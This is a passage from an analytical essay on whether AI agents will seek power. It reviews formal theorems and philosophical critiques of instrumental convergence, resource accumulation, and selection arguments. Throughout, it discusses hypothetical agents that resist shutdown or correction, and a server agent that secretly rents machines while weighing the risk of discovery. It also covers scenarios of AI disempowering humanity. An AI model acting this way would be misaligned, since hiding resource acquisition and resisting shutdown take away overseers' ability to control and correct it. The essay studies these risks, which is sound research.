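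Counting permutations gives the same answer. There are (N + 1)! ways to assign N + 1 different rewards to the states, and N! of them put the largest reward on the off state, which is one in N + 1. But this is a fraction of reward functions, and it equals a probability here only because we chose to draw the rewards at random.

Suppose instead that the company trains its agents to value being off above all else once someone asks them to shut down, and that this works for 999 agents in every 1,000. Suppose also that there are a million ways to stay on. More than 99.999 per cent of the permuted reward functions favour staying on, but only one agent in 1,000 refuses to shut down. If the training reliably produced a goal that required staying on, every agent would refuse, even if there were only one way to stay on. The count of permuted reward functions that favour staying on does not depend on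 which goal the training produces.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, likewise describes power-seeking as a tendency across possible goals, not a fact about any particular agent. Turner and colleagues argue that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking. They add that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They nevertheless suspect that bad ones may be hard to avoid.

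Turner went further in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He wrote that because most possible goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest that "the agent would very probably resist correction". That conclusion would follow if agents got their goals by something like a random draw, but the theorems do not establish that they do.

N/(N + 1) is a proportion of possible goals, not a hazard rate, so it doesn't accumulate over time. An agent whose goal makes shutdown optimal in a given situation will comply every time that situation arises. If one per cent of possible goals favour complying, asking the same agent a thousand times to shut down doesn't change what it will do.

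### What a long horizon adds

Patience matters in these models because it gives distant options more influence over the agent's decision now. To see how much, suppose that an agent that stays on must first spend one step in a waiting state before moving to its chosen final state. All the rewards, including the waiting state's, are random draws between 0 and 1. Staying on is then optimal with probability

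(1 − γ)/2 + γN/(N + 1).

An agent with a discount rate (γ) of zero looks only at the next state, so it is equally likely to prefer being off or waiting. If an agent has 99 final states to choose from, the probability that it prefers to stay on rises to about 75 per cent when γ is 0.5 and 94 per cent when γ is 0.9, and approaches 99 per cent as γ approaches one. A longer horizon here means that the agent looks further ahead, not that a rare event has more chances to happen.

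Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results that when an agent is very patient, with a discount rate close to one, "optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources", at the expense of any other agents. This is the closest their paper comes to resource expansion, and they do not prove it. They do prove that optimal policies for average reward tend to avoid shutdown, and that an action which gains strictly more power at a discount rate of exactly one still does so at rates close enough to one. They leave it to later work to connect what is optimal at a rate of one with what is optimal at rates near one, and say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

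Extending the argument from staying on to accumulating without limit requires the further premise that having more never removes an option. Owning extra machines would do the server agent no harm if it could ignore them without consequence. But renting them costs money, and the company might replace the agent if it found out. Working out where acquisition stops being worthwhile would require a model that includes such drawbacks. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more general point that results which depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to claims about a wide range of both.

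### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the theorems but disputes their use in arguments for existential risk. His objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the argument for existential risk needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems are about preserving options and avoiding shutdown. An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop it if it were already trying to take over, but gives no reason to think it would try. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad notes that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer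 agents to interact with.

He is right that there is a gap, but I think he gives too little weight to what the theorems do prove. The result about shutdown covers agents with harmless goals as well as dangerous ones. If the server agent's only goal is to keep the website running but nobody can turn it off, its owners have already lost control of it.

Thorstad's next objection concerns threat durability, meaning whether a danger would survive an easy technical fix. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around freely but never leave. There it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everywhere else the agent could go, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal.

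If agents really would enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to retire them. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that these states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, yet the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number. In the earlier example with nine ways of staying on, 90 per cent of reward functions favoured staying on. If the off state is relabelled as 91 separate states, each with its own random reward, the share falls to 9 per cent, although the machine is switched off in all 91.

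A defender could reply that real goals are about the differences between ways of staying on, such as whether the website works, and not about the differences between 91 ways of being off. This seems correct to me, but it depends on knowing something about what agents are likely to value, and the theorems were meant to work without that knowledge.

The objection I find most damaging is what Thorstad calls the motivational inertness of permutations. He considers an agent in a world with eight states. The agent values shutdown at 3, two states in a left-hand room at 2 each, two in a right-hand room at 1 each, and the rest at 0, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state in either room produces an agent that goes to that room instead. But the possibility of such swaps doesn't affect the original agent's decision, because it acts on the values it has.

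The permutations would still be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. To show why this needs an argument, Thorstad describes a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Exchanging those numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't mere luck that he doesn't have the exchanged values. Adding the options of blackmail, at −150, and murder, at −500, makes three quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

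Thorstad's values came from an upbringing that reliably teaches most people not to rob old ladies. People who worry about power-seeking doubt that AI training is as reliable, and the analogy doesn't settle the question. His objection shows that the number of alternative goals is not evidence either way, so someone who expects agents to resist shutdown must argue from how training works.

### Agents that are not optimal

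The original theorems assume perfect optimisers, which no real agent is. Turner and Tadepalli replace that assumption with a property they call retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has a setting, such as a reward function, that someone can change. Suppose also that for every setting that makes the agent choose outcome A, n rearrangements of that setting make it choose something in a larger set B, and that no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as lead to A. This result also quantifies the strength of the tendency, which the first paper had left open.

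One of their examples is a Pac-Man controlled by a dial numbered 1 to 6. On setting 1 he runs into the ghost, and on every other setting he survives. This procedure is neither intelligent nor optimal, but five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The example also illustrates Thorstad's point, since anyone who always sets the dial to 1 gets a Pac-Man who always dies. A procedure that leads to death on every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

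Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning methods to be more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early method called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not send it to another room. A method that explores the whole level can learn to go wherever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect only because those agents could not learn the complicated actions needed to resist shutdown.

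They then explicitly speculate that advanced training would give agents internal goals that vary with the reward function, in which case most reward functions would produce agents that tend to seek power. In an earlier and longer version of his paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs a detailed argument of its own. I would add that retargetability helps designers too, because if changing the rewards can direct an agent towards seeking power, changing them may also direct it away from doing so. The theorem no longer assumes that agents are optimal, but it doesn't prove which settings people will use.

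### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for training by considering only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

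Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. From this situation, it cannot return to any state it visited in training. Its training therefore does not constrain the rewards of the states it can still reach, and permuting those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If it visits such a state on the third step and every third step after that, its discounted visits add up to about 3 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.29 when γ is 0.5. So a sufficiently patient agent gains more from a given reward in a state it can revisit than from the same reward for shutdown.

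Let n be the number of states whose discounted visits add up to more than one. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of any one of these n states turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. There are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown. This is the same kind of fraction as before, but it applies to a much more relevant set of goals.

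Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list this among the simplifications they would like others to relax. Real training could instead favour goals that are easier to learn or that resemble the intended one. The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent can return to familiar states, as it could if the company had rehearsed shutdowns during ordinary operation.

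Unlike the original theorem, this version is connected to long horizons. An agent that runs for decades has more chances to meet a situation unlike anything in its training, and training may leave its goal open in a different way each time. If it had a 99 per cent chance of complying with a shutdown request in each of a hundred unrelated new situations, it would have a 63 per cent chance of refusing at least once. Whether new situations are unrelated in this sense depends on how well agents generalise from training, which the theorem does not cover.

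### A model with resources in it

None of these theorems includes resources, such as money or energy, that an agent could spend. An older model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), does include them. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent can act in each one. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region. Resources from one region can make new actions possible in another.

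Benson-Tilsen and Soares's central notion is a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces more. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels eventually produce more than was used to build them. They prove that if an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose from changes to the region.

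They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a zero to a one, and it wants as many ones as possible. If it is indifferent to the region where people live and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it destroys every digit in that region or all but one. If it cares about the region at all, it changes or destroys all the zeros there, or all but one. It interferes with the region in both cases. Plentiful resources elsewhere would not protect the region, because an agent of this kind takes resources from every region where doing so yields a net gain.

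This result concerns what a given agent will do, so it does not depend on counting goals or permuting rewards. It comes much closer to proving resource expansion, but only for an agent that maximises a single utility function and can work out the consequences of every plan. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so nothing in the environment can damage the agent unless the modeller adds a rule that allows it.

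Thorstad finds the case of indifference unsurprising, and compares it to how little he cares about the welfare of the coffee beans he grinds every morning. For agents that do care about the human region, he points out that designers would choose how much weight it gets. If the weight were large, the agent would move resources into the region instead of out of it. This is a fair reply to the worry about indifference, but a large weight isn't enough. In the toy universe it produces a region full of ones, whatever the people living there would have preferred. Designers would have to get the content of the goal right as well as its weight, and the theorem doesn't show how likely they are to succeed.

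If the server agent secretly rents machines at the market rate and they earn nothing, the money is gone and the theorem doesn't apply, because the rental isn't a cheap lunch. If the machines earn more than their rent, renting them could be a cheap lunch, provided the agent has enough time. An investment that takes seven years to pay for itself is useless to an agent that the company will retire after five, but could be worthwhile for one that expects to run for a century.

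## If resources help with most goals, will most agents pursue them?

Bostrom argues that many agents are likely to pursue resources because resources help with a wide range of goals. His argument is less formal than the theorems and applies more broadly. But what an agent does also depends on what it would have to give up to pursue resources, how likely it is to fail, and what else it wants.

### From useful to catastrophic

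Thorstad finds three claims in arguments of this kind, each stronger than the last. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

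Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he isn't willing to sacrifice them for a large gain. Goal Realization is about goals taken one at a time, but an agent with several goals has to weigh them against each other.

An agent with no scruples may also decline to pursue something useful. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. He warns that the common phrase "will be incentivised" blurs the difference between something being useful for an agent to have and being rational for it to pursue.

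Suppose the server agent cares only about keeping the website up. It expects ten hours of outages a year, which it could cut to two by secretly renting extra machines. If the company discovers the machines, it will replace the agent with a worse one that allows a hundred hours of outages a year. Renting is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 8 per cent. Having extra machines would help the website at any level of risk, so Goal Realization always holds, but Goal Pursuit holds only when the risk is below that threshold.

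Some people reply that these costs will be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about costs such as lost time, but the chance of failure isn't a desire. If a more capable agent could cut the chance of discovery from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, it would rent the machines it previously had reason not to rent, even though its goal hadn't changed.

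Goal Realization is less simple than it looks because Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. One extra dollar barely improves the server agent's chances. If that counts as promoting its goal, nearly everything promotes nearly every goal, and very little follows about what agents will do.

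The largest step in the argument is the last one, from seeking resources to causing catastrophe. Thorstad, like most people, hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people rob banks, and fewer still seek permanent control over humanity. He thinks people don't seek such control partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most of them find it unappealing. However, people are a narrow sample of possible agents, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows a capable agent to want almost anything.

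### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom the assumptions that a superintelligent agent has desires, and that we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible desires unless someone designs them carefully. He then asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others.

Each complete possible history has a utility, a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. Before learning anything about the agent, we expect the same utility for every history, and we think each history's utility is as likely to be a given amount above the expected value as below it. Learning one history's utility gives us no information about the others. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the histories' utilities, weighted by how likely each history is if the agent performs that act.

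Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent draws, and because the draws are symmetric, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. The odds are therefore even when the only options are to rent secret machines or not, and when they are to stay safe or play one round of Russian roulette.

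Decisions with several steps are different, as Gallow illustrates with a game he calls Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent must take the tenth if it gets that far, and we draw the value it places on each prize from the same distribution. For any two prizes, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. But taking the first prize means giving up the other nine, and the first is the agent's favourite only one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of 90 per cent.

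So Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. The same arithmetic made most reward functions favour staying on over shutting down. But he denies that the bias he finds is a bias towards survival. In one game, the agent can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and it gets the same choice again if it survives. With at most ten rounds, it has eleven plans, from never playing to playing ten times. Gallow assumes for illustration that the agent is equally likely to follow any plan. It then has a 91 per cent chance of playing the first round and a 53 per cent chance of dying during the game.

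Gallow also finds that an agent whose values follow a bell curve is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable consequences. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources is especially predictable, and he suspects that improving one's own intelligence is less so, because the agent can't foresee what its improved self would choose.

The remaining bias is towards the agent keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or accept new desires that will make it choose A. It will accept the new desires only if it prefers "changed, with A" to both "unchanged, with A" and "unchanged, with B". If all three values come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow counts this as support for one item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item, arguing in *A Timing Problem for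 Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

A choice can be more likely than any of its alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow notes that if you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't pick either. He concludes that we should not think it more likely than not that a random agent will seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

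His argument supports a weaker conclusion than this. He says that for most items on Bostrom's list, "there are decisions in which" a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, which stopping to hoard resources would only delay. But Bostrom claimed that resources help in a wide range of situations, not all. A few exceptions are compatible with that claim, just as one dangerous design doesn't show that most designs are dangerous.

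### Actions that strengthen later actions

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper on the forum LessWrong in 2023, a commenter objected that none of his models contained actions like those on Bostrom's list. Gaining resources is useful because it makes later actions more effective, but nothing the agent does in Take or Wait has this effect.

The commenter proposed a model in which a thousand numbers describe the world and the agent has a million moves. An ordinary move changes one number by 0.01. The agent could instead use its first move to improve its technology, after which each move changes a number by 0.1. Gallow's theorem about pairs still applies, so any one plan with the improvement is as likely to beat any one plan without it as to lose. The commenter argued that nearly all of the *best* plans could still start with the improvement.

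Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes work against each other. If an early action allows more choices later, more plans include it, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had "no idea which of these biases will win out". The commenter then proposed removing both biases by making the world fully predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions with or without the improvement. The commenter conceded that the answer would still depend somewhat on how we sample the agent's desires.

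Whether most agents pursue a resource can depend greatly on how their goals are distributed, as a small invented model shows. An agent has three moves, each turning a dial up or down by one from a starting position of 0. It can give up its first move to fit a stronger motor, after which each move turns the dial by ten. Without the motor the dial can finish at −3, −1, 1 or 3, and with the motor it can finish at −20, 0 or 20. If the agent's value for each position is an independent random draw, all seven positions are equally likely to be its favourite, and it fits the motor only 43 per cent of the time. If it instead wants the dial as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100, it fits the motor 89 per cent of the time.

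By contrast, an agent with a target values nearby positions similarly. Other commenters complained that Gallow's independence assumption rules this out. The complaint seems fair, since an agent that wants a website up all year will usually be nearly as pleased if it is down for a minute. But any replacement would be an assumption about what agents want, and Gallow's broader claim is that nobody can predict their behaviour without one. The published paper keeps the draft's decision problems, theorems and conclusion, and it adds no model with the kind of actions the commenter asked for.

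### When is one option more powerful than another?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he assumes less about the agent's goals than Gallow does. He assumes that every way of assigning utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, that no assignment is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

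Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for an agent that must choose between a situation with more of something, such as power, and one with less. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose more as to choose less, strict if it is more likely to choose more, and absolute if it chooses more with probability one.

He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance that the website stays up and a 30 per cent chance that it goes down. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and he gives four precise definitions of "wider".

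| Situation A gives more power than situation B if | Strongest convergence that holds |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery in B, and others too | Strict |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range, so A allows some improvement on each of them whatever the agent wants | Absolute |
| A offers every lottery in B, and others too, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | Weak |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range once we swap the labels of some outcomes | Strict |

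These results support some of Bostrom's list. Survival is strictly convergent because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could, roughly speaking, get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others as well. If money, energy or computing power made an agent better at achieving anything at all, acquiring them would be absolutely convergent, but Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so the first two definitions will rarely apply exactly.

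Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney treats a living agent that does nothing as having the same prospects as a dead one. In Gallow's model, the agent may care about the difference and prefer to be dead. Tarsney accepts that an agent might likewise dislike seeking power, and that this possibility would rule out absolute convergence. He doubts that it threatens the weaker kinds of convergence, because if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

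The main limit on prediction is that many options can't be ranked by power. Tarsney uses a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes to prove that no complete ranking could be convergent. The power to veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. The power to promote lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving a chance of about 8 per cent for each of the other nine.

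An easy-to-please agent, which gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, will want the veto, because its expected utility is then 1, compared with 0.92 from the power to promote. A hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, will want the power to promote, because its expected utility is then 0.25 instead of 0.11. To predict which power an agent will choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can't work that out if we know nothing about agents' goals.

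Rankings are much more informative when absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is available. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a good guide to the behaviour of agents with a real chance of such power, unless pursuing it has very serious downsides or their prospects are already very good without it. Convergence may be a poor guide in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

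Tarsney gives no general figure for how much more likely a random agent is to choose more power. But he points out that "a 50/50 chance" of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good answer to anyone reassured by Gallow's conclusion, because a probability of no more than 50% could still be higher than anyone would accept for a catastrophe.

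An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. If several friends all want mushrooms on a pizza, but each would give way to anyone who suggested something else, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### The case for expecting expansion

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe relies on more than convergence. In Thorstad's presentation, it has six premises about the period up to 2070. The first two are that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable to build, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that aligned agents, whose objectives don't lead them to behave in unintended ways, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some misaligned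 agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, that this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six probabilities. If each were 80 per cent, the product would be 26 per cent, which is still alarming. The premise about power-seeking concerns only some misaligned agents. A single agent would be enough if it were capable of succeeding and nobody could stop it, although Thorstad holds that the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a claim about a wide range of agents.

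According to Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, attempting a takeover is rational only if an agent can plan in pursuit of goals, has the right kind of goals, and has overall incentives that favour the attempt, which includes seeing a realistic chance of success. These conditions exclude many systems, including the server agent if its owners watch its spending closely.

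Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the strongest version of convergence in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare agents to drivers, who have very different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. They expect a superintelligence built with present methods to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of which it could best achieve by keeping today's people happy, alive and free. Besides the goals on Bostrom's list, it would want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, and it wouldn't control the deadline for doing so.

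In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single open-ended desire is enough to keep an agent from ever having enough resources. A person wants only so much oxygen but might go on improving the world for as long as there were cheap and enjoyable ways to do it, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. Likewise, an agent might satisfy most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the one goal that remains.

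The formula for accumulating risk makes this argument more precise if we replace years with desires. If each of an agent's m desires has an independent chance q of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. When q is one per cent, this is 63 per cent for a hundred desires and 99.996 per cent for a thousand. But the chances may not be independent. If one feature of training makes all of an agent's desires easy to satisfy, having a thousand of them adds little risk.

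Arbital adds a reason to expect stronger convergence as agents become more capable. Two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way, because each is more likely to find the best solution. Similarly, capable agents with different goals would be less likely to overlook a strategy that is useful for all of those goals.

Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an agent must either care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh that harm. He calls these catastrophic underweighting and rapid swamping, and asks why we should expect either.

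If an agent has an open-ended desire for resources, no fixed penalty will restrain it once enough resources are within reach. Suppose an agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million units and every star it can use as a gain of one unit. It will leave people alone while it can reach only a thousand stars, but not once it can reach two million. Restraining it regardless of how many stars it could reach would require an absolute prohibition or a penalty that grew as fast as the potential gain.

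Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand their goals so badly. He points out that many of the standard examples come from very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they were meant to open. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model can understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about what it would do, since an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it.

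Yudkowsky and Soares overstate what one open-ended desire can do. Even the faintest desire for more would be enough to cause expansion if expansion had no drawbacks, but when it risks destruction or conflicts with another goal, the desire has to be strong enough to outweigh them. They also stress the "almost" in their claim that resources serve almost any goal, and accept that an AI could care deeply about people. Their forecast therefore depends on developers failing to build one of the exceptions.

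### Which goals make a long horizon matter?

A goal is bounded if there is a limit to how well an agent can achieve it, and unbounded if it is always possible to do better. This affects the risks an agent will take. Suppose a bounded agent has achieved 99 per cent of the most it could achieve, and an attempt to seize more resources would either get it the last 1 per cent or leave it with nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99 per cent. Now suppose an unbounded agent values resources in proportion to their amount, and an attempt would either multiply its holdings by a million or leave it with nothing. This attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in a million.

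An agent with bounded utility isn't necessarily cautious. If it has achieved only 10 per cent of its maximum utility, it will accept the same gamble whenever the chance of success is above 10 per cent.

Whether an agent pursues resources also depends on how much it values the future. Suppose its resources grow by 5 per cent a year while it reinvests them, and it cares about the total it eventually spends on its goal. Waiting one more year multiplies the value of that spending by 1.05γ, where γ is the discount rate from the theorems. If γ is 0.9, waiting reduces the value by 5.5 per cent, so the agent spends its resources immediately. If γ is 0.99, waiting increases the value by about 4 per cent, so it keeps expanding. An agent that doesn't discount the future will reinvest until the end of its horizon, so a longer horizon leads to more expansion. After a century, it will have about 131 times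 what it started with.

An agent whose goal is complete once the milk arrives gains nothing from what happens over the following century. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips would keep checking its count indefinitely only if checking had no downside. Suppose the agent has a one per cent doubt that it has finished, each check reduces that doubt to a tenth of its previous level, and making a check is as bad for the agent as a 0.01 per cent chance of failure. The first two checks are worthwhile, but the third is not, because it would reduce the doubt by only 0.009 percentage points.

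Developers might also satisfy some unintended desires on purpose. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends this for desires that take few resources to satisfy, provided that the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and that satisfying them doesn't make it less useful or risk making it more ambitious. For example, if an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, developers can arrange for that. Redwood warns that the method won't work indefinitely as AIs become vastly more powerful than humanity. It also can't satisfy an open-ended desire, since no amount would be enough.

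How long an agent runs is separate from how far ahead its goals reach. *Summary existential risk from power seeking AI*, which condenses Carlsmith's argument, notes that a system with only short-term objectives is unlikely to attempt a deception that would benefit it only much later. If the server agent cared only about each day's uptime, running it for a century would give it 36,500 separate one-day goals, none of which would justify an investment that took seven years to pay for itself. Conversely, an agent that the company will retire after five years could want the website to be running in fifty years' time, which would give it a reason to secure machines that will keep running after it is retired.

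## Could a few expanding agents come to dominate?

According to the selection argument, even if hardly any agents want more than their owners gave them, the few that do could end up with most of the resources, because whatever grows faster makes up a rising share of the total. Unlike arguments about goals, this argument doesn't depend on what most capable agents would do.

Suppose some agents reinvest everything they earn, start with one billionth of the world's computing power, and increase their holdings 5 per cent a year faster than everyone else. The ratio of their holdings to the rest grows by a factor of 1.05 each year, so after t years it is 10⁻⁹ × 1.05ᵗ. These agents hold half of the total when the ratio reaches one, at t = ln(10⁹)/ln(1.05), or about 425 years. They hold only 0.2 per cent after 300 years, but 23 per cent after 400 and 99 per cent after 519.

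Making the expanders rarer at the start doesn't help much. If they began with a trillionth of the total instead of a billionth, they would reach half only 142 years later. Removing them works far better. If owners or regulators shut down 6 per cent of the expanders' holdings each year, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.94, or 0.987, each year, and the expanders' share halves about every 53 years. The break-even rate is about 4.8 per cent. At 4 per cent, the expanders still reach half, but only after about 2,600 years.

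Selection can only work on agents that exist, so the mere possibility of an expander is not enough. If each new agent had a one-in-a-billion chance of being an expander and people built only a million agents, the chance of getting even one would be 0.1 per cent. The tendency to expand must also survive copying and retraining, and a company that retrains its agents every year may erase it. Finally, the growth advantage must last. In the example, the expanders' holdings take more than four centuries to grow a billionfold relative to everyone else's.

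Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will supply these conditions. He expects companies and armed forces to adopt agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power, and he argues that agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may be better at persisting. He suggests resisting this through the design of agents' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. By a rough estimate, better motivations that made expanders a thousand times rarer would delay their dominance by 142 years, or prevent it if no expanders remained. Constraints that cut the growth advantage from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would delay it by about 1,660 years. Institutions that removed expanders faster than the break-even rate would prevent it for as long as the institutions lasted.

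### Selection inside a single agent

Selection might also operate within one agent. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that a superintelligence able to maintain itself would be a changing population of parts, including programs, chips and factories, and that some parts would spread at the expense of others. They call the outcome substrate-needs convergence, because the system would increasingly serve the physical needs of its own material, or substrate. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it.

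Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps. Petillo aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and doesn't say whether it is true.

1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Among these effects, some newly learned or assembled parts will act in more growth-oriented ways than the system intended.
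4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system could have.
6. Parts that are best at meeting their own needs therefore replace the rest over time.
7. The physical needs of silicon machines and carbon-based life are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
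9. A superintelligence will therefore eventually expand until it destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

The variation in step 3 could come from code the system learns, hardware it assembles slightly differently, or old parts it connects in new ways. Petillo compares growth-oriented parts to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most of them, but some resist and kill the body. He writes that whether a superintelligence would do better or worse than an immune system is a question about likelihood, which he leaves aside in his summary.

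Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* uses temperature to illustrate the incompatible needs of machines and humans. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, and computation runs best in extreme cold, while human bodies need something close to room temperature. But people already live near silicon furnaces, and the difference becomes lethal only if the machines change conditions across the whole planet, so this premise depends on their growth never stopping. Petillo replies that selection would act on every part all the time, and that sceptics should explain what would keep any of the biosphere off limits indefinitely. People have a reason not to destroy the environment that machines would lack, because people need it to live.

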